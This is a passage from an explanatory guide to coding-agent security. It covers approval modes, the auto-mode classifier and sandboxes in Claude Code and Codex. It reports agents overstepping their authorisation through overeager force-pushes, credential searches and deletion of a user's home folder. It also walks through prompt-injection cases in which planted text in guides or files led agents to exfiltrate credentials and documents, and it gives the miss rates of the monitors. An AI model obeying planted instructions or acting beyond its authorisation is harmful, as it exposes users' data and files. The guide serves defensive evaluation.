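The first line adds almost no work or risk, because listing junctions changes no files and an agent can do it while still in plan mode. The developer also doesn't need to know in advance that any junctions exist. The developer should still ask to see the list before the deletion starts, because in Felder and colleagues' experiment, the steps that agents using ordinary plan modes dropped were mostly tests and final checks.

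## How can text that an agent reads turn it against its user?

A language model can't reliably tell its user's instructions apart from instructions that someone else has written into a file or web page. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, planting text where an agent will read it and take it as an instruction. If an attack succeeds, the agent acts for the attacker, whereas in the accidental deletions it was trying to help its user. Training now makes most of these attacks fail, but not all, and the harm from a successful one depends on what the agent can access.

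### One stream of text

Suppose the developer of the notes application asks the agent to add a feature that exports notes to an online calendar. The agent reads `export.py`, then looks up the calendar company's integration guide on the web. The harness adds both to the context window, after the standing instructions and the developer's request. The model chooses its next action based on all of this text, which it receives as a single sequence of tokens.

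The harness can label which tokens came from the user and which came from a web page, and AI companies train their models to respect these labels. But this learned behavior can fail. An operating system checks which account made a request before it deletes a protected file, while a language model has no equivalent check on the source of an instruction.

An agent can't defend against planted instructions by ignoring every instruction in a file, because the developer wants it to follow some of them, such as a README's explanation of how to run the tests. The agent therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and an attacker will try to make the planted ones look as if they do.

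The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on websites that mix visitors' text into database commands. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, but language models offer no such separation. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone tricks a model into producing something embarrassing or forbidden. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as the AI company's problem, although an attacker could take the developers' own data.

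### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things, which an ordinary coding session often does.

| Condition | In the calendar task |
|---|---|
| Access to private data | The source code, a settings file with a hosting token, a copy of customers' notes |
| Exposure to untrusted content | The integration guide, bug reports from strangers, other people's packages |
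| A way to send data out | Commands that use the network, web requests, changes proposed to a public project |

Taking away any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. But an agent that reads hostile text and can change files could still damage them without sending anything anywhere.

PromptArmor, a company that sells monitoring of AI products, showed that Google's coding editor Antigravity can meet all three conditions. According to Willison's collection *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, hidden text in an online integration guide could lead the agent to collect credentials and code from the project and send them out through its browser. The user only had to ask for help with an integration, much like the developer in the calendar task.

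The third condition is the easiest to overlook because data can leave through a feature that seems harmless. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an office agent that could send email without approval, but only to the user's own inbox. Opening such an email could load images from an outside website, and the image requests could carry private data, including links for downloading the user's files.

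### Risks from connected tools

Connecting more tools makes it more likely that a session meets all three conditions. Willison's example is an early version of GitHub's official MCP connector, which met them all by itself. It could open private projects, propose public changes and read bug reports that anyone can write. A vendor can fix a flaw like this in its own product, but it can't protect users from tools they combine themselves, such as one that reads email and another that posts to the web.

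Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) warns that checking a connector doesn't check the data that comes through it. A GitHub connector can pass every malware scan and still deliver a README that contains an attack. If a tool runs on somebody else's server, its owner can also change how it behaves after the user has approved it. If it runs on the user's own computer, the user can read the code and stay on one version. Anthropic advises trying unreviewed remote tools on fake data first.

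### Why planning doesn't remove the risk

Plan mode gives only partial protection against hostile text. The user sees what the agent intends before it changes anything, but the agent reads the project and searches the web while planning, so it can come across such text before there is a plan to review. Plan modes mainly restrict edits, and an attacker can steal data without any. Continue's plan mode, for example, leaves every connected tool available, possibly including one that can send data out.

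Hostile text can also shape the plan. Suppose an attacker edits the calendar guide to recommend a small helper package that they control. Step 2 of the agent's plan might then read "install the calendar helper package and use it in `export.py`". Most reviewers would accept this, since plans often include installing a package. They couldn't tell whether the agent knew the package from training, found it in the project or took the idea from the planted text.

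It helps to ask the agent where each step came from, as Waypoint does for assumptions. But here the agent could accurately answer "the integration guide", and the user still wouldn't learn that a stranger had edited it.

Approving a plan may even give a step planted by hostile text more authority than the text itself had. Anthropic raises a similar concern about subagents. A main agent may trust a subagent's report more than a raw web page, because the report seems to come from within its own system, even when the web page determined what the report contains. Claude Code has an option to clear the conversation when the user approves a plan. This removes the hostile page from the context window, but any step that came from the page stays in the plan, with less evidence of its origin.

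An instruction that an attacker gets into CLAUDE.md or the agent's saved memory can affect later sessions, because the harness loads it every time the agent starts. It may already be in the context window when the developer begins planning a new task.

A plan would be much harder to corrupt if the agent wrote it before reading anything from outside. This usually isn't practical for coding, because a good plan depends on reading the project. Planning first would also help only if the harness then enforced the plan, which Claude Code doesn't do.

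### Claude Code's project settings

On February 25, 2026, the security company Check Point published *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a report on flaws in how Claude Code handled a project's settings files. Teams use these files to share their configuration, so a developer who downloads a project gets them along with the code. The harness itself acted on the settings, so the attacker didn't need to mislead the model.

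A malicious project could make Claude Code run commands and start outside tools as soon as the developer opened the project. It could also redirect Claude Code's traffic to capture the developer's API key, the credential that authorises and pays for use of Anthropic's models. This could all happen before the developer confirmed that they trusted the folder. Check Point notes that a stolen key could also expose files that the developer's whole team shared in Anthropic's cloud. Two of the flaws are listed in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852.

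Anthropic fixed the flaws before Check Point published them. Claude Code now waits for the user to trust a folder before it starts outside tools or contacts Anthropic's service. Anthropic attributes this group of flaws to Claude Code reading the project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Careful planning would not have helped, because the damage could be done before the developer typed a request.

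### Claude Cowork and confidential documents

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated an attack on it. The researchers gave Cowork a folder of confidential real estate documents, then added a file of the kind people find online, which contained hidden instructions. When they asked Cowork to analyse the documents, it sent one to the attacker's account without asking for approval. That document contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. PromptArmor didn't report any theft from real users.

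Cowork ran its commands in a virtual machine that blocked most of the internet but had to allow Anthropic's own service, which accepts file uploads. The block therefore did not stop the document from being uploaded there. The researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying weakness in Claude's chat product. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged his report but had not fixed the problem.

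The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model. In a separate test, PromptArmor also got Claude Opus 4.5 to send out customer records, even though that model resists injection better.

Anthropic has since added a filter inside the virtual machine that blocks requests to its service unless they carry the session's own credential. Cowork can still reach the service but can no longer upload files to a stranger's account. Anthropic concluded that permitting an address means permitting everything that anyone can do there.

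At the time, Anthropic was advising users to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor and Willison both think this is unfair to people who don't program, and they are right. The hidden text was nearly invisible, and someone who doesn't read code has little chance of spotting a suspicious network request.

### Malicious Nx packages that used the victims' own agents

In August 2025, attackers used coding agents to search for secrets they could steal. They had obtained a token for publishing Nx, a widely used tool for building software, and released malicious versions over about two hours. Installing one ran a program that collected passwords and access tokens and posted them publicly on GitHub. BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI Tools to compromise NX developer package* describes the attack as the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools this way.

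The program looked for agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon on the victim's computer, started them with their permission checks off, and asked them to list files likely to hold secrets. The request came from hostile code already running on the computer, rather than from text the agents came across while working, but they had no way to detect that the user hadn't typed it.

*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, used data on more than a thousand victims to measure how well this worked. About half of the victims had at least one of the agents installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of the requests to Gemini failed because, by default, it couldn't look outside its working directory. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and found 14 or 15 harmless files.

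The agents helped to steal files in fewer than a quarter of cases. The roughly 20,000 files contained fewer than 100 different working secrets, compared with more than 2,000 in the whole attack. Ordinary malicious code caused most of the damage. More capable agents would presumably search better, but they might also refuse more often.

According to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*, the package registry npm removed the malicious versions about two hours after the last one appeared, and Nx's owners cancelled the stolen publishing token an hour later. GitHub hid the stolen data the next morning. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) estimates that the data had been public for about eight hours, long enough for others to copy it.

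The malicious versions were available for only a few hours, but almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub hid the data. Attackers used such tokens to make more than 6,700 private projects public. GitHub then cancelled most of the tokens, leaving about 5% valid.

### How often do injections succeed?

AI companies and outside testers measure resistance by attacking an agent many times and counting the successes. The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt has the same chance `p` of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of `n` attempts succeeds is:

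```
P(at least one success) = 1 - (1 - p)^n
```

If `p`, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent. In adaptive tests, attackers revise the text after each failure, which should raise the chance, but some targets resist every version, which lowers it.

The figures below are for Anthropic's models in 2026. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's report on that model's system card, the document of test results that a company publishes with a model. The Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the Fable 5 figures come from Digital Applied (2026). Gray Swan is a security company whose tests several developers use.

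| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen, without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan's agent test | 1 | About 0.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | The same, adaptive | 100 | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
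| Opus 5 | The same | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

The same model can be very hard to attack in one setting and easy in another. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attacks in the coding environment, but when it controlled a screen, attackers usually succeeded within 200 attempts. A coding agent that also operates a browser or other programs may therefore be less safe than its coding score suggests. Comparisons between tests are also unreliable. Opus 4.8's 2.09% doesn't show that it was less secure than Opus 4.6 when coding, because the attacks may have been stronger.

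A good overall result can also hide a weak area. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best score so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. But on coding and computer-use safety tests, it scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that the model and its safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection, and criticises Anthropic for reporting this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both accounts could be right if Mythos 5 was better than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos Preview. The next version, Mythos 5.1, did better on the external benchmark, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls it the company's most robust model to date on that test.

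An attack that succeeds in 0.1% of attempts may pose a negligible risk to any one user, since most sessions contain no attack. If one session in 1,000 contained hostile text, for example, about one in a million would end in a successful attack. But an attacker doesn't need to reach a particular user. If agents read the same planted text 20,000 times, a 0.1% success rate would produce about 20 victims. An attacker can also test different versions of the text on their own copy of the agent and publish only the one that works best.

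### Is better training enough?

The case for relying on training and filters is stronger than it was a year ago. According to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers will also look for methods the test left out.

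Willison doubts that filters can solve the problem, because a product that stops 95% of attacks would fail by the normal standards of web security. Current models stop well over 95% of attacks in many tests, but his reasoning still applies when attackers can keep trying. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in presenting its models as safe, also writes that protection in the model isn't enough on its own.

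Better training would probably do little against attacks that trick the user into giving the agent a malicious instruction. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee gave it to Claude Code. The setup steps included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences mainly detect instructions that conflict with what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

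Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the outside address would have stopped that theft. Such limits work no matter how convincing the text is. But people can also get them wrong, as the Cowork case shows, and strict limits make an agent less useful, since an agent without web access couldn't read the calendar guide.

Both kinds of protection are worth having, but access limits matter more when the data is valuable. *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* (Borah, 2026) cites Anthropic's view that the impact of a failure depends on what Claude can read and what it may do. The developer of the notes application could give the agent made-up notes for testing and keep the hosting token elsewhere. The developer might then lose some source code to a malicious calendar guide, but not the customers' notes.

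Access limits are much weaker against an injection that makes the agent write insecure code. The agent needs to edit `export.py` to do its job, so the limits would have to permit the harmful change. If the developer then releases the changed code, the attacker can reach the real notes through the application itself. Someone has to catch the change by reading the code before release.

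## Who approves the agent's actions, and what gets through?

In most new Claude Code sessions, a second model, rather than the user, approves the agent's actions. In Anthropic's tests, this classifier caught a much larger share of dangerous commands than people did. But it missed 17% of a small set of real overeager actions, and in an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, it missed most of the unsafe actions.

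### Six ways to approve actions

The table sets Claude Code's six permission modes, as Anthropic documented them in November 2026, beside the closest settings in Codex.

| Who or what decides | Claude Code mode | What runs without asking the user | Closest Codex setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, each time | Manual | Reading project files, read-only commands | Read-only sandbox with approval requests |
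| The user, except for edits | Accept edits | The same, plus edits and common file commands in the project, including deletion | Ask for approval, which also runs other commands in the project |
| The user, after reading a plan | Plan | Reading and exploring, while edits wait for the plan's approval | `/plan` with read-only permissions |
| A second model | Auto | Reading and most project edits, plus whatever the classifier allows | Approve for me, also called Auto-review |
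| Rules written beforehand | Don't ask | Read-only actions and anything the rules allow; the rest fails | Approval policy `never`, where the sandbox sets the limit |
| Nobody | Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Full access |

Codex and Claude Code ask for approval at different points. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that limits what Codex can reach and an approval policy for requests to go beyond those limits. Even with "Ask for approval", Codex could therefore delete a file inside the project without asking, while Claude Code in manual mode would ask first.

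Codex used to have a stricter policy, "untrusted", that required approval for any command that could change something. According to the developer Blake Crosley (2026), in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, OpenAI removed it in August 2026, and it has no direct replacement for a project the agent can write to.

In the same month, Claude Code began making auto mode the default on individual and Team plans, and it later did so on every plan. Sessions that run from a script start in manual mode, where any action that needs approval fails unless the user has set up something to approve it. OpenAI recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and users of its desktop app must enable the two looser modes in the settings before selecting them.

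Claude Code ignores a project's settings files if they would start a terminal session in auto mode or bypass permissions. This presumably prevents a downloaded project from loosening the checks on itself, a problem similar to the flaws Check Point found.

Claude Code requires confirmation before an agent deletes the home folder, the working directory, or a whole drive. In auto mode, the terminal blocks the command if nobody answers within two minutes. The command that ended in `~/` and destroyed a Mac user's files in 2025 should now trigger this prompt. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands, so it doesn't replace a sandbox.

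### Why a deny rule is firmer than a request

Users can write rules for particular actions in addition to choosing a mode. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a matching action run without a question, an ask rule forces a prompt even in auto mode, and a deny rule blocks the action in every mode. The developer of the notes application might write:

```
"permissions": {
  "allow": ["Bash(pytest)"],
  "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
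  "deny":  ["Edit(billing/**)"]
}
```

The agent can then run the tests without asking, has to ask before it sends code to the shared repository, and can't use its editing tool in the billing folder. The main exception is that an extension the user installed can approve some calls that a deny rule would otherwise block.

The developer could instead type "leave the billing folder alone". The model will probably comply, but the harness doesn't enforce the request as it would a rule. Auto mode runs most edits inside the project without sending them to the classifier, so the classifier wouldn't normally catch an edit to the billing folder.

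In auto mode, a request such as "don't push" gets more protection because the classifier reviews that kind of command. The classifier treats the request as a reason to block the action until the user withdraws it, and the agent can't override it by deciding that some condition has been met. The classifier rereads the conversation before each decision, so the protection is lost if earlier messages are replaced by a summary that leaves the request out. A deny rule avoids this problem because it is stored in the settings file.

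Permission given in conversation is also narrow. Telling Claude "you can force-push" doesn't unblock a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared repository. The user has to name the branch, and the approval normally covers a single action.

Rules match the text of a command rather than its effect. An allow rule for every Python command therefore permits nearly anything, since a Python script can delete files or contact a server. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends such broad allow rules but keeps narrow ones, such as a rule for running the tests. A deny rule for one command can also leave other ways to get the same result, and blocking them all requires a limit enforced by the operating system.

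Codex has similar rules for commands that run outside its sandbox. According to Crosley, when several rules match a command, Codex applies the strictest.

### Does approving 93% of prompts show carelessness?

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%, which the company takes as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

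The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people read the prompts, because most of what an agent asks to do is harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who approved everything without reading would approve 100%. Codex's automatic reviewer, which isn't affected by fatigue, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

To detect carelessness, researchers need to know how people respond when asked to approve dangerous actions. They could plant several such requests in a session and record who rejects them and whether people catch fewer as the session goes on. Measuring how long people spend reading each request would also help, since nobody can assess a long command in half a second.

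Anthropic ran the first of these tests with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
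| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. This is much better evidence of careless approval than the 93%. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the testers who answered that many prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

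The testers weren't working on their own code, and people paid to complete a study may expect its environment to be safe. Developers protecting their own files would probably do better than 13.6%. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published when it announced the new default. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that people push back more when they have a proposal to consider than when they see one command after another. It doesn't show that they review plans well, since a rejection may only mean that they want something added.

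### What people do to avoid the prompts

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn the checks off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed all Python scripts or something equally broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

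*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff had allowed every command that begins with "python". A product that requires approval for every action may therefore end up with fewer actions checked than one that rarely requires it, because the users most annoyed by the prompts are likely to remove them.

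### How experienced users supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. The study covers late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode was available.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

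Anthropic interprets this as new users approving each action in advance, and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the higher rate of interruptions doesn't prove that experienced users pay closer attention. Users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer correct the agent at a prompt, so they have to interrupt it. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up early.

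The reasons for interrupting are mixed as well. In about a third of cases, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which fits Anthropic's interpretation. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Interrupting an agent works best against mistakes that develop slowly, such as spending ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program. The script that deleted files through the test copy finished too quickly to interrupt. A person or a program has to check fast, hard-to-reverse actions before they run.

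The agent sometimes stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Auto mode now encourages Claude to keep working without asking, so some of this checking may have been lost.

### How the approval classifier works

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules. It then allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project, partly because the user can review edits later through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and connected tools.

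The classifier is a language model, by default Claude Sonnet 5 as of November 2026. It receives the user's messages, the contents of CLAUDE.md and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it that an action is safe. It also doesn't normally receive the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could have planted instructions.

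In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate but made it block actions the user had clearly asked for.

This selective view makes the agent's honest mistakes harder to catch. In the test copy case, the classifier could have read the deletion script and the instruction to leave the original alone, but not a directory listing that showed the junctions. Deleting the old copy was also part of the job, so the classifier might well have allowed the script. It would probably have had a better chance of stopping the agent in the PocketOS case, since its rules treat searching for usable credentials and deleting resources the agent didn't create as reasons to block.

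According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer, by contrast, sees the results of tool calls and can run its own read-only checks, although it rarely does so. It could in principle discover where a folder leads, but it is also more exposed to hostile text. It reviews only actions that need permission to go beyond the sandbox or that involve certain connected tools.

Claude Code's classifier, as first published, works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is prompted to block uncertain cases. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same information, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower check runs only occasionally.

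By default, the classifier blocks the agent from running production deployments and database migrations, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, or irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. In the notes application, it should therefore stop the agent from running the `deleted_at` migration on the live database unless the user has specifically asked for that. It should let the agent install packages that the project already lists.

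When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier also reviews a subagent's task, actions and final report. If it finds a problem at the end, it adds a warning to the report, which partly addresses the concern that the main agent will trust a subagent too readily.

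### What the published error rates mean

Anthropic measured two kinds of error, blocking an action that was safe and allowing one that was dangerous. It used three sets of actions.

| Test | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | Blocked although safe | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Allowed although dangerous | 6.6% | 17% |
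| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | Allowed although dangerous | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces needless blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 actions, but the classifier then allows 57 of the 1,000 attempted thefts, up from 18. Anthropic accepted more misses because constant false alarms might have driven users back to working without checks.

The 17% miss rate means about 9 of the 52 overeager actions were missed. With so few cases, chance could have changed the result substantially, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

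The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. They therefore exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those, since whatever fooled a person might also fool a model. The cases also come from a single company, whose staff know these agents unusually well.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and Claude might decide to force-push, which is related to the request but not authorised by it. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

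The risk of a session depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous, as well as on these percentages. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, for example, the classifier would block about eight of them and allow about two, and it would also block 40 safe ones. Five of every six blocks would be needless, so a user who looked through the blocked actions could easily learn to dismiss them.

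### An independent test and some newer results

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The user's goal was clear, but the request didn't fully specify the target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk. The 128 requests, all for work on servers and deployments, led to 253 actions that changed something.

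Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions (confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). One reason is that 36.8% of all actions were edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't review. Among the 160 actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The miss rate was highest for cleanup jobs, at 92.9%. Several of the accidental deletions in the news also began with a request to clean something up.

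Ji and colleagues point out that this result doesn't contradict the 17%, because the two tests used very different tasks. They deliberately chose difficult tasks, so 81% is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. It is still a good reason not to rely on the classifier to work out what a vague request permits. These figures describe the April version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since changed.

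Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of the attacks. Apollo then retested it on others that Anthropic had never had access to, and the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%, which slightly overstates the improvement because it includes the attacks Anthropic had seen.

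Trębacz and colleagues published similar tests of Codex's Auto-review. In their illustration of 10,000 actions, based on use inside OpenAI, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720. Codex finds a safer alternative for four of the seven rejected actions, so the user is asked about three actions instead of 720. In tests with synthetic cases, the reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections.

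| Reviewer | Dangerous actions tested | Missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One planted command each | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The same commands | 11.0% | Not reported |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 31.9% of those reviewed |
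| Claude Code's auto mode | Apollo's attacks, after the changes | 7% | Not reported |
| Codex's Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

Only the first two rows cover the same commands, so the table can't show whether Claude Code or Codex has the better reviewer. Auto mode's range of results suggests that the type of task matters more than any single headline figure.

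### How much does review add against prompt injection?

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded under Auto-review and 19.03% under Full access.

Auto mode's zero successful attacks are mostly due to the models themselves. When Anthropic's latest models ran with permissions bypassed, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Automatic review made a bigger measurable difference in Codex, where it cut successful attacks by about 70%. The comparison between the two companies may already be out of date, because the attacks were developed against an older Claude model and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

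Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation of the zero result. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley reports that in August Johann Rehberger described an attack from outside the test set that succeeded in three of five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that auto mode can still fail.

### Careful review, habitual approval and no checks

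The classifier is a clear improvement over having no checks, even though it misses 17% of dangerous actions. Anthropic built auto mode with that comparison in mind, but its *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended isolated environments for the first version.

The classifier probably also does better than a person who approves by habit, judging by the planted commands. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged, checking for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker, because people may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. Auto mode would also look safer than it is if the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in that mode.

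Nobody seems to have measured how well careful human review works. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action. A careful developer may know things the classifier can't, such as which server the customers use. But it is hard to stay that careful through a whole day of approval prompts.

A developer can keep manual approval for the few actions that matter most. The notes application's developer could work in auto mode, deny edits to the billing folder, and add an ask rule for the command that runs migrations. The developer is more likely to read an approval prompt that appears once a week than one that appears 50 times in an afternoon.

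## What do sandboxes and backups protect, and what do they leave exposed?

A sandbox blocks an agent's commands from reaching files and network addresses that the task doesn't need, and it would probably have prevented several of the deletions in the news. It protects the folder the agent is working in much less, because the agent has to be able to change the files there. If the agent deletes those files, the user needs a backup that the agent couldn't also destroy.

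### Approving a command and limiting its reach

Approval determines whether a command may run, and a sandbox limits what the command can reach while it runs. The person or program approving a command has to predict its effect, mostly from its text. A sandbox doesn't depend on that prediction, because the operating system checks each attempt to change a file or open a connection as it happens.

Suppose the notes application's developer has a rule that lets the agent run `pytest` without asking. One test is meant to delete a temporary folder it creates, but a mistake makes it delete the developer's documents instead. The rule still allows the command because its text is `pytest`. A sandbox that permits changes only inside the project would block the deletion, and the test would fail with an error.

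Inside the project, however, a sandbox can't distinguish a deletion the developer wants from one nobody asked for. It would let the agent delete `archive.py`, the old file that wasn't in the plan. Only an approval step could prevent that deletion, so the two controls work best together.

### The local sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Codex's sandbox is on by default, while Claude Code users have to turn theirs on with `/sandbox`. The comparison below draws on Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Sandbox*. WSL2 runs Linux inside Windows, and hooks are commands that run automatically at certain points in a session.

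| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| What it covers | Shell commands and the programs they start | The same, plus Codex's own file edits |
| Where commands can write | The working directory and a temporary folder, apart from some settings files | The same, but the project's `.git` folder is also read-only |
| Where commands can read | Almost the whole computer | Almost the whole computer |
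| Network | Each new address needs approval | Off unless the user allows it |
| What falls outside it | The agent's file and web tools, connected tools, hooks | Web search, connected apps |
| Windows without WSL2 | No sandbox | A separate Windows sandbox |

If the developer blocks reading of a folder in Claude Code's sandbox settings, shell commands can't open it, but the agent's own file-reading tool still can. Permission rules do carry over to the sandbox, so with the sandbox on, the developer's rule against editing the billing folder also stops a Python script from changing it, which the rule alone couldn't do.

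Commands can also run outside the sandbox. By default, Claude Code runs commands unprotected if a program that the sandbox needs is missing. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. The user has to approve the retry in manual mode, and the classifier reviews it in auto mode, but a matching allow rule lets it through with no prompt. Someone in manual mode who has allowed all Python scripts has therefore also allowed them to run outside the sandbox. Strict sandbox mode turns these retries off, and a separate setting stops Claude Code from starting if the sandbox can't run.

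Codex had a similar weakness until recently. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that Codex's Linux and Windows sandboxes allowed access to locations they couldn't evaluate, such as some network drives. Since version 0.150.0, the sandboxes have blocked that access.

In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI responded to a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. He said this happened most often when users had given Codex full access and neither the sandbox nor Auto-review was running. The model tried to change the setting that stores the home folder's location so that it pointed to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. OpenAI has an interest in attributing the deletions to users' settings, but the explanation is plausible because the default sandbox wouldn't let a command delete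 files across the home folder.

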